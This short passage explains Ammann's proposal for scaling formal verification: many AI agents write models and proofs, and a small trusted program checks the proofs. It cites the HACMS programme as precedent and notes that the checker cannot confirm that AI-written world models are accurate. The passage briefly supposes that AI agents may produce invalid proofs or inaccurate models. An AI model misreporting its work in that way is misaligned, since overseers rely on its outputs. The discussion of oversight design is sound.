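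Another long-standing objection is that the effort of writing proofs grows quickly with the size of a system. Ammann proposes having many AI agents write the models and proofs, and a small trusted program check the proofs. The program can reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it, so nobody needs to trust the agents to write valid proofs. HACMS, a US defence research programme, provides a precedent in software. Its proved components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

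However, the checking program can't verify that a world model written by an AI agent is accurate. Ammann lists how much people can rely on the agents among the programme's open questions.
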